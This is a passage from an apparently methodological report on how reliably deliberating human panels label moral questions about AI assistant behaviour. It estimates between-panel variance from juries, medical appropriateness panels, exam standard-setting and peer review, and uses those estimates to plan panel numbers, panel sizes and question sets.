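Panel reliability depends on the question set as much as on the panels. The reliability of 0.78 for panels of ten came from a variance of 2.0 between questions and 0.56 between panels. If the evaluator keeps only contested questions, whose average verdicts are closer together, and the variance between questions drops to 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.47 even though the variance between panels is still 0.56. Adding obvious cases at both ends of the scale, such as reporting a fire and reading a diary aloud, could raise the variance between questions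 to 6.0 and the reliability to 0.91.

In practice, reliability on the contested questions is likely to be even lower, because panels probably differ more on them than on obvious ones. A single reliability for a mixed set may therefore hide poor labels on exactly the questions for which the evaluator convened panels. Comparing reliabilities between benchmarks is misleading for the same reason, unless each is reported with its variance components.

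### Yes/no verdicts and kappa

Researchers can calculate both correlations for yes/no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, but the values are harder to interpret. They often report kappa instead, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. For example, if two panels each judge the same 100 questions and disagree on ten, their observed agreement is 0.90.

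| Share of yes verdicts | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |

The panels agree on 90 questions in both cases, but when nearly every verdict is yes, two panels that ignored the questions would still agree on 82. The extra eight therefore provide less evidence that the verdicts depend on the question. Kappa is an intra-class correlation here. In the second case, the covariance between the two panels' verdicts is 0.85 − 0.9² = 0.04 and the variance of each panel's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so their ratio is again 0.44. With more than two panels and many questions, Fleiss' kappa is close to the one-way form. Shrout and Fleiss also note that, for yes/no ratings, the consistency of an average is equivalent to the Kuder-Richardson Formula 20, a classical measure of test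 reliability.

Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) compared synthetic preference labels with the majority choices of human annotators on 150 pairs of AI agent transcripts. The labels matched 73.3% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.468, which is about what 73.3% agreement gives when guessing would match half the time. Two teams of three annotators judged 75 pairs each, with no overlap. Each pair therefore has only one majority choice, so these data can't be used to estimate how reliable the majority choices were.

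The number of categories matters too, because with three or more, a coefficient can count some mismatches as worse than others. In *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), four graduate students classified 40 statements from deliberations as opposing, neutral or supportive. For the same ratings, Fleiss' kappa was 0.397 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.558. Fleiss' kappa treats all mismatches as equally bad, whereas the paper's alpha treats a mismatch between "neutral" and "supportive" as smaller than one between "opposing" and "supportive".

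Turning a rating into a decision lowers the correlation as well. If panels' average ratings are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.60, and each panel says yes when its average is above the middle of the distribution, the correlation between yes/no verdicts is 0.41. A kappa of 0.41 from majority decisions and a reliability of 0.60 from average ratings could therefore come from the same panels.

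### What discussion adds

The correlation between members' answers after discussion may partly reflect similarities that existed before anyone spoke. If organisers assign people to panels at random, the correlation between members' initial answers should be close to zero, and the increase after discussion measures the effect of the shared experience.

Suppose the members of the five panels had voted privately on arrival, with 9, 6, 8, 5 and 8 yes votes. The between-panel mean square is 0.225, the within-panel mean square is 0.245, and the member correlation is −0.01. After discussion, the correlation is 0.30. The three panels that leaned most towards alerting the daughter moved further that way, and the other two moved further against. The total only rose from 36 yes votes to 37, so an evaluator looking only at overall opinion would miss these shifts. With only five panels, the estimates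 are imprecise: the 95% interval for the correlation on arrival runs from −0.06 to 0.36.

The comparison has an advantage over measuring whether people's opinions converge. Goyal and colleagues analysed two international deliberative polls with control groups that only filled in the questionnaires. The variance of the controls' answers typically fell by about 6–7% the second time, without any discussion. An evaluator could mistake this for convergence. But if the evaluator sorts the controls into imaginary panels, the member correlation should stay at zero, because they answered alone.

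The correlation can still rise when panels grow no further apart, because its denominator includes the member variance. If discussion halves the disagreement within panels, for example, the correlation goes up even though the differences between panels stay the same. An evaluator should report the two variances alongside it. The rise also includes the effects of everything else that panel members shared after the first questionnaire, such as the facilitator.

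Random assignment justifies the comparison only within the pool from which the organisers drew. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied nearly 3,000 Americans who discussed the federal budget in 19 cities. Within each city, the organisers assigned participants at random to tables of about ten. If one city was more conservative than the others, people at the same table there would start out alike, so an analyst has to remove differences between cities first. Esterling and colleagues also warn that answers contain random error, so a raw change in someone's answer is partly noise. If this noise is independent between members, it lowers both correlations but cannot create a rise where none exists.

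When organisers choose the composition of groups, the initial correlation need not be zero. In the balanced groups of three it would be negative. Gronlund, Herne and Setala discuss the possible drift of like-minded groups towards extremes. Such groups are the opposite case, because if half contain only supporters and half only opponents, the correlation is 1 before the discussion begins. Subtracting the initial correlation from the final one then means little. It is better to predict each person's final answer from their initial one and calculate the member correlation of the residuals.

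Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence of how a correlation might develop. In a third event, 617 participants from American colleges discussed policy proposals in 116 randomly composed groups. A language model scored each statement as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). A group whose average statement was one point more supportive moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. Among members who had said nothing about that proposal, the difference was 1.2 points, so hearing the discussion may have been enough to change their views. But the study was observational, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would also have spoken differently.

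### Published values

The most direct published figures come from *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015). Carman and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to one of four deliberation methods or to a control group that only read the materials. The 961 deliberators met in 76 groups, most of them designed for 12 people, and discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the evidence. Total deliberation time ranged from two to 20 hours. The correlation of outcomes within groups was mostly below 0.02, so Carman and colleagues did not adjust their standard errors for it. AHRQ, the US health research agency that funded the trial, had assumed 0.03 in its planning document, *Supporting Statement B* (2012).

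For groups of 12, a correlation of 0.02 inflates standard errors by about 10%, so the decision made little difference to most results. It is harder to defend for the longest method, the citizens' panels, where 98 people were split among only four panels and the same correlation gives a design effect of nearly 1.5. On whether evidence should outweigh preferences in treatment decisions, the panels shifted 0.23 points more than the controls on a five-point scale, with a reported standard error of 0.09. Allowing for the correlation would raise the standard error to about 0.105, and an analyst would have only four panels from which to check the correlation.

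Even a trial of this size cannot measure such small correlations precisely. With 76 groups of about 12, the standard error is around 0.015, so an estimate of 0.02 is compatible with anything from zero to 0.05. The trial also measured changes in knowledge and general attitudes, which may not have the same correlation as final answers to a specific dilemma. Facilitators followed guides with step-by-step activities and set prompts, which probably made the groups more alike than looser discussions would have.

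The deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed, with 372 randomly assigned groups averaging about 15 members, allow a rough calculation of the member correlation. The standard deviation within groups fell by only 0.013 on a 0–1 scale. From a starting value of 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues use in an illustration, that fall reduces the variance within groups by about 10%. If everyone converged on the same view, none of that reduction reflects differences between groups, and the correlation could be zero. If the overall spread of opinion stayed the same, the lost variance reappeared between groups, and the correlation is about 0.10. In groups of 15, a correlation of 0.10 gives a design effect of 2.4, so even this small fall could mean that fifteen participants provide only about as much information as six independent ones.

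## Finding plausible values for between-panel variance in earlier studies

An evaluator who can run only one or two panels must take a value for between-panel variance from studies in which several panels judged the same questions. Research on public deliberation provides little beyond the correlations among group members, which range from 0.02 to about 0.10 in health deliberation and deliberative polls. But researchers have run replicate panels to study juries, medical guidelines, exam pass marks and peer review.

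The number to look for is the standard deviation of verdicts on the same question, relative to the length of the scale. A reliability is unsuitable because it depends on the choice of questions. *Why do reviewers disagree?* studies reviewers for four research funders. Reviewers for one funder, Dam, disagreed least about individual applications, but their scores had the lowest reliability of the four because the scores covered the narrowest range.

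### 509 mock juries

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports an experiment with 3,048 jury-eligible citizens in 509 mock juries, nearly all of six people. An earlier version, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman, 1999), describes the procedure in detail. Each jury in Phoenix, Arizona, considered one of 15 personal injury cases, such as a child who swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine. The jurors watched a video of the case, privately recorded their judgments, and then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict.

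Each jury tried to agree on two verdicts for its case. One was a rating of how severely to punish the defendant, from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe). The other was an amount of punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Some juries started with the rating and others with the amount, but the order made no significant difference. 91% of the juries agreed on a rating and 82% on an amount in the time available. The analysis covers the 401 juries that agreed on both, about 27 per case.

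Exxon helped fund the research while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and it stood to gain from evidence that juries set such awards erratically. The results for ratings are less suspect because they make juries look fairly consistent.

The dollar awards varied widely. With a median award of $1 million, the middle 80% of juries would range from about $150,000 (the median divided by 6.61) to $7.74 million. Sunstein and colleagues compared the real juries with "statistical juries", whose award was the median of the members' judgments before discussion. The middle 80% of those would range from about $350,000 (the median divided by 2.88) to $4.11 million. (One sentence of the paper swaps the labels for these multiples, but its dollar examples show which labels are correct.) On a logarithmic scale, the variance between real juries was about 2.5 times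 the variance between statistical ones.

Much of the variation came from converting judgments into dollars. Among the 90 juries that agreed on a punishment rating of exactly 4, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million. The 1999 paper's explanation is that a dollar scale has no upper limit and no reference point to give the numbers meaning. As a result, a few very large awards dominate any calculation in raw dollars. Differences between cases accounted for 10% of the variance in jury awards in dollars, but 54% after taking logarithms, close to the 53% for ratings. An evaluator who wants a quantity as a verdict, such as how many hours an assistant should wait before alerting someone, should therefore analyze its logarithm or use a bounded scale with labelled points instead.

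The 1999 paper also gives a much lower figure, 6%, for the share of variance in awards that comes from differences between cases, but this figure is wrong. To simulate replication, the paper repeatedly drew one jury per case and correlated the resulting sets of 15 verdicts. The typical correlation was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. It then squared 0.24 to get 6%. But both sets of verdicts contain noise, so the correlation itself estimates the share, and squaring it counts the noise twice. This calculation therefore gives 24%. The gap between 24% and the 10% from the direct analysis shows how unstable estimates are when awards are this skewed.

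### What the juries' ratings imply

*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* contains enough figures to calculate the between-panel standard deviation for ratings. Jury ratings across all cases had a standard deviation of 2.37, which is a variance of 5.6. Differences between cases accounted for 53% of that variance. The remaining 47%, or 2.6, was between juries that heard the same case, which gives a between-panel standard deviation of 1.6 points.

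Other figures in the paper point to less variation. Its count of juries at each rating gives an overall standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2.37, and subtracting the variance of the case averages leaves a standard deviation of 1.4 points within a case. The correlation of 0.69 implies about 1.2. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so a planner should use a range of 1.2 to 1.6 points, or 15–20% of the scale. That is 1.5 to 2.0 points on a 0–10 scale, at least twice the 0.75 invented for the bills question.

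By the same reasoning, individual jurors' ratings of one case had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A unanimous rating from six people therefore carries about as much information as ratings from two or three people answering alone.

This can be consistent with Sunstein and colleagues' finding that deliberation made ratings neither more nor less predictable, if predictability means how well the verdicts separate the cases. Juries gave higher ratings than their members to severe cases and lower ratings to mild ones. The standard deviation of the case averages rose from 1.5 for individuals to 1.8 for juries. If disagreement between juries widened in proportion, the correlation between the ratings of two sets of juries would stay the same, but each label's error in scale points would grow.

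These values probably overstate the variation between well-run panels, because the mock jurors had only half an hour and had to be unanimous, and juries of six average out individual differences less than juries of twelve. Each jury heard only one case, so the spread combines the panel effect with the question-by-panel effect. An evaluator who uses the same panels for 20 questions therefore can't estimate from this study how much of the error those questions would share.

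### Medical panels whose verdicts became standards

Medical researchers, much like model evaluators, have used panels to produce labels for judging someone else's decisions. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, nine experts rate many short clinical scenarios, meet to discuss them, and rate them again. Researchers then use the final ratings to decide whether real patients received operations they didn't need.

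In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran the whole process three times for each of two procedures. They drew the panels by stratified random sampling from lists of nominated experts, so the panels are true replicates. For coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart), any two panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94–96% of scenarios, and on whether it was necessary in 92–93%. For hysterectomy, the three pairs of panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 88%, 70% and 74% of scenarios.

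The between-panel variance of a verdict coded 1 or 0 is half the probability that two panels disagree. If a share *p* of all panels would say yes to a question, two panels disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The hysterectomy panels disagreed on about 23% of scenarios on average, so the average between-panel variance was 0.113 and the standard deviation 0.34. For inappropriate coronary procedures, the 5% disagreement rate gives a variance of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

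Kappa was nearly the same for hysterectomy (0.51) and coronary overuse (0.52), although panels disagreed more than four times as often about hysterectomy. The coronary panels seldom called anything inappropriate, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

Low rates of disagreement can still matter a great deal when the verdict is rare. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. For necessary procedures, the variation was only 20%.

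*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) used the same replicated panels to estimate how often a single panel errs. For overuse of hysterectomy, a panel correctly identified 89% of inappropriate scenarios and 86% of those that were not inappropriate. For coronary overuse, the figures were 68% and 99%. Two panels that err independently at the hysterectomy rates would disagree on 20–24% of scenarios, which is consistent with the 23% observed.

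Errors of this kind also bias the overall share of yes labels. Suppose 10% of hysterectomies are truly inappropriate. A single panel would judge 89% of those and 14% of the rest inappropriate, which is 21.5% of all hysterectomies. Shekelle concluded that earlier applications of the method had overestimated overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated overuse of coronary revascularization. For a moral question, the "true" verdict can only be the one that most panels of the same kind would give, but the bias works the same way. If a benchmark contains few questions on which most panels would forbid an action, a large share of its "forbidden" labels may come from unusual panels.

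*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) gives a sense of how much more panels differ when the panel procedure changes as well. One panel consisted entirely of eye specialists, one was a multispecialty panel that met, and one was a multispecialty panel that worked by mail. All three judged the same 2,894 scenarios. The two multispecialty panels classed 6.6% and 7.3% of scenarios as overuse, against 0.4% for the eye specialists. On 1,020 actual operations, the eye specialists and the multispecialty panel that met each judged 92% appropriate, while the mail panel judged only 70% appropriate and left 26% uncertain.

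The weighted kappa among the three panels was 0.53. This figure is relevant to an evaluator who claims that labels would be similar under other reasonable ways of choosing and running panels. It isn't an estimate of between-panel variance for any single procedure, because the organisers deliberately varied the membership and format, and people who vote by mail are not a panel in the sense used here.

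### Exam pass marks

Clauser and colleagues found a large panel effect in four of their six exam exercises but not in the other two. Some of that difference may be chance, because with three panels per exercise and normally distributed verdicts, the estimated variance can easily be a tenth of the true value or three times it. Still, the result is a good reason not to base a plan on the value from one favourable exercise.

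*Recommending cut scores with a subset of items* (Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow, 2010) reports the pass marks that two panels, of 18 and 17 people, recommended for a 300-question Canadian dental licensing exam. Using the Bookmark method, in which judges mark a place in a booklet of questions ordered by difficulty, the panels recommended 216.3 and 218.4. Using the Angoff method, in which judges rate each question separately, they recommended 214.1 and 204.4, although the second panel saw only a random half of the questions and the researchers doubled its result. Under the Angoff pass marks, 10.5% and 5.6% of candidates would have failed.

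The standard deviation of two verdicts is their difference divided by √2, which gives 1.5 exam points (0.5% of the scale) for Bookmark and 6.9 points (2.3%) for Angoff. Chance in selecting members could alone explain either difference, since the spread of opinion within the panels implies a typical difference of about 5.6 points.

These values are far too low for moral questions. The two panels trained together, and between rounds they saw how real candidates had performed, including how many would fail. That information moves every panel towards a similar answer, and a panel deciding whether an assistant may break a confidence has no equivalent information.

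### Grant panels

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, used panels that were closer to ordinary deliberating panels. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and formed four panels of 8 to 12, which considered overlapping sets from a pool of 25 real cancer research applications. For each application, three panel members read it closely and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Each panel discussed only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. After discussing an application, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members recorded theirs privately. The panel's verdict was the average of all its members' final scores, multiplied by ten.

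At least two panels discussed each of 12 applications. Pooling the published scores for these applications gives a between-panel standard deviation of 9.3 on the 10-to-90 scale, or 12% of the scale's range. One application received scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is roughly 7 to 13, which is somewhat too narrow because the scores all come from the same four panels.

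There are signs of a panel effect too. The first panel gave the worst score to seven of the ten applications it shared with other panels, although its preliminary scores had been no harsher than average. Pier and colleagues recorded members challenging one another's scores seven times in the first panel and one to four times in each of the others. They argue that each panel develops its own understanding of what a number means. If so, organisers might reduce the panel effect by using examples to define the points of the scale before discussion begins.

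Pier and colleagues conclude that after discussion, reviewers in the same panel agree more and different panels agree less, but most of the apparent rise in disagreement between panels could come from how applications were selected for discussion. Among the applications that several panels discussed, the range of the panels' average scores (counting only the three assigned reviewers) rose from 0.71 to 1.31 points. But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had liked it at first, which made the preliminary scores look more alike than they were. Across all 25 applications, the preliminary averages had a between-panel standard deviation of about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.9 after discussion for the 12 shared applications.

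Discussion also made these panels less precise in another way. A standard deviation of 0.8 for the average of three reviewers implies 1.4 for a single reviewer. The average of ten independent reviewers would then have a standard deviation of only 0.44 points between groups. The panels' verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.93, so the verdict of a panel of about ten was roughly as precise as the average of two independent reviewers. One likely reason is that most members had not reviewed the application and were expected under the rules to stay within the range that the three assigned reviewers had announced.

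Pier and colleagues also report an agreement coefficient of −0.05 between panels' final scores. An evaluator shouldn't use this value, because the panels had already discarded the weaker half of the applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that restricting the range in this way has lowered the reliabilities in several earlier studies. A reanalysis with the full range of applications found values of 0.6 or more.

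### Conference committees

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a larger test of peer review at the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers) on each committee. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If the committees were equally noisy, 45% of the variance in these average scores came from something other than the paper.

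The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23.0% of them, compared with about 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if certain borderline recommendations are treated as consistent with each other. The committees agreed much less on which papers to select for special presentations. One would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

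The 23% disagreement rate matches that of the hysterectomy panels, so it gives the same standard deviation of 0.34 for a yes/no verdict. The two tasks have little else in common, but in both a substantial share of cases lay near the line between yes and no. An evaluator should expect the same of a benchmark made of contested questions. The special presentations are a further reason for caution when labeling only extreme cases, such as the worst answers an assistant could give.

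### Why the spread of opinion before discussion cannot replace replication

Individual answers given before the discussion can't show how discussion affects the variance between panels. Evaluators may still estimate that variance from them, because replicating panels is expensive and they usually have plenty of individual answers. They can divide the variance of these answers by the number of panel members, or draw simulated panels from a pool of respondents.

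Both methods assume that a panel's verdict summarizes opinions its members already held. The statistical juries used the same people and cases as the juries that deliberated, so comparing the two tests this assumption, and for dollar awards it failed badly. An award at the 90th percentile was about 12 times the award at the 10th among statistical juries, and 51 times among juries that had deliberated. According to the 1999 paper, the statistical juries that Sunstein and his colleagues had used in an earlier study substantially understated how unpredictable jury awards are.

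The initial opinions also give the wrong centre for the distribution of jury awards. Averaged over the 15 cases, the median award rose from $385,000 for individuals to $1.51 million for juries. Resampling the jurors' first answers would not have revealed this increase, because it resulted from the discussion. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to arguments for higher awards being more persuasive than arguments for lower ones.

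No single correction factor will solve the problem, because discussion increases the variance by different amounts in different studies. The factor was 2.5 for dollar awards on the logarithmic scale. For the grant panels it was about 4.5, comparing the actual variance with that of ten independent reviewers. In the health deliberation trial, a member correlation of 0.02 gives a factor of only 1.2 for groups of twelve. The factor can be less than 1 if organisers balance the panels or if the briefing brings everyone round to the same answer. The spread of initial opinions is therefore a sensible first guess at the minimum variance between panels, but not a guaranteed lower bound.

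The best evidence for estimating between-panel variance from individual scores comes from conference review. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated two committees using reviewers' scores from another machine-learning conference, ICLR. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 23.0% measured in the 2021 experiment. However, conference reviewers write their reviews alone, and their discussions are often brief. The match therefore supports using individual scores when people barely influence each other, whereas a deliberating panel is meant to let its members change each other's minds. Confirming the simulation's result also required replicated committees to compare it with.

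The same caution applies to calculations of how many people a panel needs. *Why do reviewers disagree?* estimates that funders would need 8 to 15 independent reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. A single panel of 15 reviewers would not reach it if discussion made their verdict only as reliable as that of two independent reviewers.

### A table of planning values

The table converts these results into values for planning. For ratings, it gives the standard deviation, on a 0–10 scale, of verdicts on one question. For yes/no decisions, it gives the share of questions on which two replicate panels would disagree. The cautious value is the higher end of the range for each kind of verdict.

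| Verdict | Evidence | Planning value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 private answers after facilitated discussion | Health deliberation trial; deliberative polls | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average of 8–12 experts' scores, some announced aloud | Pier and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Unanimous rating by six people | *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Unanimous amount with no upper limit | Sunstein and colleagues | Factor of 4.6 | Factor of 4.9 |
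| Yes/no, most questions clear | Shekelle and colleagues, coronary | 5% | 8% |
| Yes/no, many questions contested | Shekelle and colleagues, hysterectomy; *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* | 23% | 30% |

The first row is a calculation, because neither source reports the spread of panel averages for a single question. It uses the starting value from the deliberative polls, a standard deviation of 0.245 for individual answers on a 0–1 scale. On a 0–10 scale this is 2.45, which gives a total variance of 6.0. With a member correlation of 0.02, 0.12 of this lies between panels and 5.88 between members. For 12 members the between-panel variance is 0.12 + 5.88/12 = 0.61, a standard deviation of 0.78. For six members it would be 0.12 + 5.88/6 = 1.10, a standard deviation of 1.05. The cautious value uses a correlation of 0.10.

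An evaluator can adjust the first row for panel size in this way, but not the rows for unanimous verdicts. Nobody has measured how much unanimous ratings would vary between twelve-person panels in the mock-jury experiment, and a larger panel may discuss differently as well as combine more opinions.

None of the rows comes from panels judging how an AI assistant should behave. The first row is the closest match in procedure to the bills question, which has private answers after a facilitated discussion. The mock juries are closer in subject, since they also made moral judgments about a particular story. A reasonable plan is to start from a standard deviation of 1.0 and check whether the design still works at 2.0. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of panels needed for the same precision. If that many panels is unaffordable, a small pilot with replicate panels is more useful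 than searching further for a value to borrow.

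## Planning how many panels, members and questions to use

A planning value for between-panel variance applies to a single verdict. When an evaluator averages many verdicts, how fast that variance shrinks depends on which panels judge which questions. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model is stricter or more permissive than panels in general, over a fixed set of 20 questions. The evaluator subtracts the panels' average from the model's average, so any error in the panels' average carries over in full to the result.

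### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, the same *K* panels judge all *n* questions. In a nested design, each question has *K* panels of its own. With *m* members per panel, the variance of the average verdict is

crossed: σ²_P/*K* + σ²_QP/(*nK*) + σ²_M/(*nKm*)

nested: (σ²_P + σ²_QP)/(*nK*) + σ²_M/(*nKm*)

Both formulas divide each variance component by the number of separate draws that enter the average. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives this rule for essays marked by several raters. A crossed design has only *K* draws of the panel effect, because a strict panel is strict on every question it judges, while a nested design has *nK*. The variance between questions, σ²_Q, appears in neither formula because the set of questions is fixed. If the 20 questions were a sample from a larger pool, both formulas would gain a term σ²_Q/*n*.

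The table uses the invented variances from the bills question (0.1 for the panel effect, 0.3 for question-by-panel and 1.6 for members), with ten members per panel and three panels per question.

| Questions | Panels, crossed | Standard error, crossed | Panels, nested | Standard error, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.19 | 240 | 0.05 |

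For 20 questions, the crossed variance is 0.033 + 0.005 + 0.003 = 0.041, and the nested variance is 0.007 + 0.003, which comes to 0.009 when the terms are added before rounding. With three panels, the first crossed term stays at 0.1/3 = 0.033 however many questions the panels answer, so the standard error of the crossed design cannot fall below 0.18.

In Brennan's example, adding questions reduces the error faster than adding raters, because his essay prompts vary more than his raters do. There is little gain beyond three raters. In the ratings that Shrout and Fleiss published, the variance between judges is about 5.2 and the residual variance only 1.0, so adding judges would help more and adding questions would hardly help.

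### What crossing offers in return

The nested design is more precise for the same number of verdicts, but it needs 600 people instead of 30. Fourteen crossed panels would match the precision of the sixty nested ones. If a panel costs 3,000 to set up and each member costs 150, sixty panels of ten cost 270,000. Fourteen cost 63,000, plus the cost of having each panel discuss 19 more questions. The crossed design is cheaper as long as each additional question adds less than about 780 per panel in pay, room hire and facilitation.

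Time limits the design more than money does. At ninety minutes per question, a panel needs 30 hours to get through 20 questions. One compromise is to divide the questions into four blocks of five and assign three different panels to each block. This takes 12 panels, each meeting for one day of 7.5 hours, and gives a standard error of 0.13.

Crossing also separates the variance of the panel effect from that of the question-by-panel effect, whereas a study in which each panel answers one question can estimate only their sum, 0.4. The split matters for planning the next study because it changes the standard error. With three crossed panels and 20 questions, the standard error is 0.20 when the panel effect accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4, but it would be 0.32 if the panel effect accounted for 0.3.

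When the same panel judges both items in a comparison, its general strictness cancels out. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated studies from professional translators' ratings of machine translations and measured the probability that a second study would agree with every significant difference found in the first. Having the same rater judge all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled that probability in the English–German data. If panels judge models' answers directly, each panel should therefore see every model's answer to a question.

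The crossed formula somewhat understates the standard error because it leaves out consistent differences in how strict members are. Adding people reduces the effect of these differences, but adding questions does not. If they account for 0.4 of the 1.6 in member variance, the standard error for three crossed panels rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The nested design is unaffected because each person answers only one question.

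### More questions or more verdicts per question

Researchers who have studied individual raters disagree about how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. Riley and colleagues recommend one rater per item and as many items as possible, because studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models using seven data sets. For many common metrics, they found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few, and that collecting as many as 100 per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than adding items.

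The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, and errors in single ratings tend to cancel in an average. One of the main metrics in Homan and colleagues' study is the distance between a model's answer and the average human rating for the same item. Noise in that rating inflates the distance for good and bad models alike, and adding items does not remove the inflation.

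The same choice arises with panels. Sixty nested panels could judge 60 questions once or 20 questions three times. The standard error of the estimated average verdict over a large pool of similar questions is 0.21 with 60 questions and 0.33 with 20, so more questions are better for estimating that average. But with one panel per question, the evaluator cannot estimate the between-panel variance, and each label is as noisy as a single verdict. A reasonable compromise is to give 40 questions one panel each and five questions four panels each.

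Homan and colleagues treat ratings as anonymous, as if new raters judged every item. The same four researchers dropped that assumption in the May 2026 paper by Pandita and colleagues. In their simulations on DICES, the set of 350 chatbot conversations, one method drew new raters for each conversation, while the other tracked raters by drawing them once and keeping all their judgments. Tracking raters more than doubled the p-value for accuracy at 5,000 ratings. When the researchers made the two models more alike, the difference between them was significant with 25,000 ratings without tracking. With tracking, it was not significant even with 50,000 ratings, the largest number they tried.

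They also used 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters for a whole batch. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it redrew whole batches. For mean absolute error, the requirement rose from 500 to 1,000.

These raters worked alone, so the sizes of the effects do not carry over to panels. The direction does, because a rater or panel that judges many questions brings the same tendency to each. A DICES rater corresponds to a crossed panel, and a toxicity batch to a block of questions with its own panels. Evaluators should record which panel gave each verdict and keep a panel's verdicts together in any resampling. They will also have far fewer panels than DICES had raters (123), which makes the panel effect harder to estimate.

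### How large each panel should be

A larger panel gives a more precise verdict but leaves less money for other panels. Let each panel cost *c*_P to set up and each member *c*_M, and let ρ be the member correlation. For *K* panels of *m* members judging one question, the variance of the average and the total cost are

variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*] / *K*

cost = *K* × (*c*_P + *c*_M × *m*)

Multiplying the two removes *K*. The product contains two terms that depend on panel size: ρ*c*_M*m*, which grows with *m*, and (1 − ρ)*c*_P/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

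*m* = √[(*c*_P/*c*_M) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With costs of 3,000 and 150 and a correlation of 0.2, the result is √(20 × 4) = 8.9, or about nine members. Because the formula does not include the budget, List and colleagues (2011) advise experimenters to choose the group size first and then run as many groups as they can afford.

The best panel size depends heavily on the correlation, which is usually the least certain input. NIH recommends using realistic estimates from data, but the published estimates for deliberation are imprecise. The last column gives the extra cost of reaching the same precision with 12 members, regardless of the correlation.

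| Member correlation | Cheapest panel size | Extra cost with 12 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 13 | under 1% |
| 0.20 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 16% |

A panel of twelve is a fairly safe choice at these prices. Moderate errors in panel size add little to the cost, and at a correlation of 0.2 any size from 6 to 14 costs at most 5% more than the cheapest size.

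Holding too few panels is a worse mistake, because no number of members can make up for it. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that below a certain number of groups, a trial cannot reach the desired power even with infinitely large groups. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 0.3 on the bills question could use seven panels of 7 (49 people), six panels of 12 (72 people) or five panels of 32 (160 people). Four panels of any size would be too few, because the variance between panels alone would add 0.4/4 = 0.10 to the squared standard error, which can be at most 0.3² = 0.09.

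The calculations so far are for a single question. For an average over 20 crossed questions, the same method gives a best panel size of about four, because averaging over questions already removes most of the member variance. This result depends on the optimistic assumption about members, and if 0.4 of the member variance is lasting strictness, the best size returns to nine.

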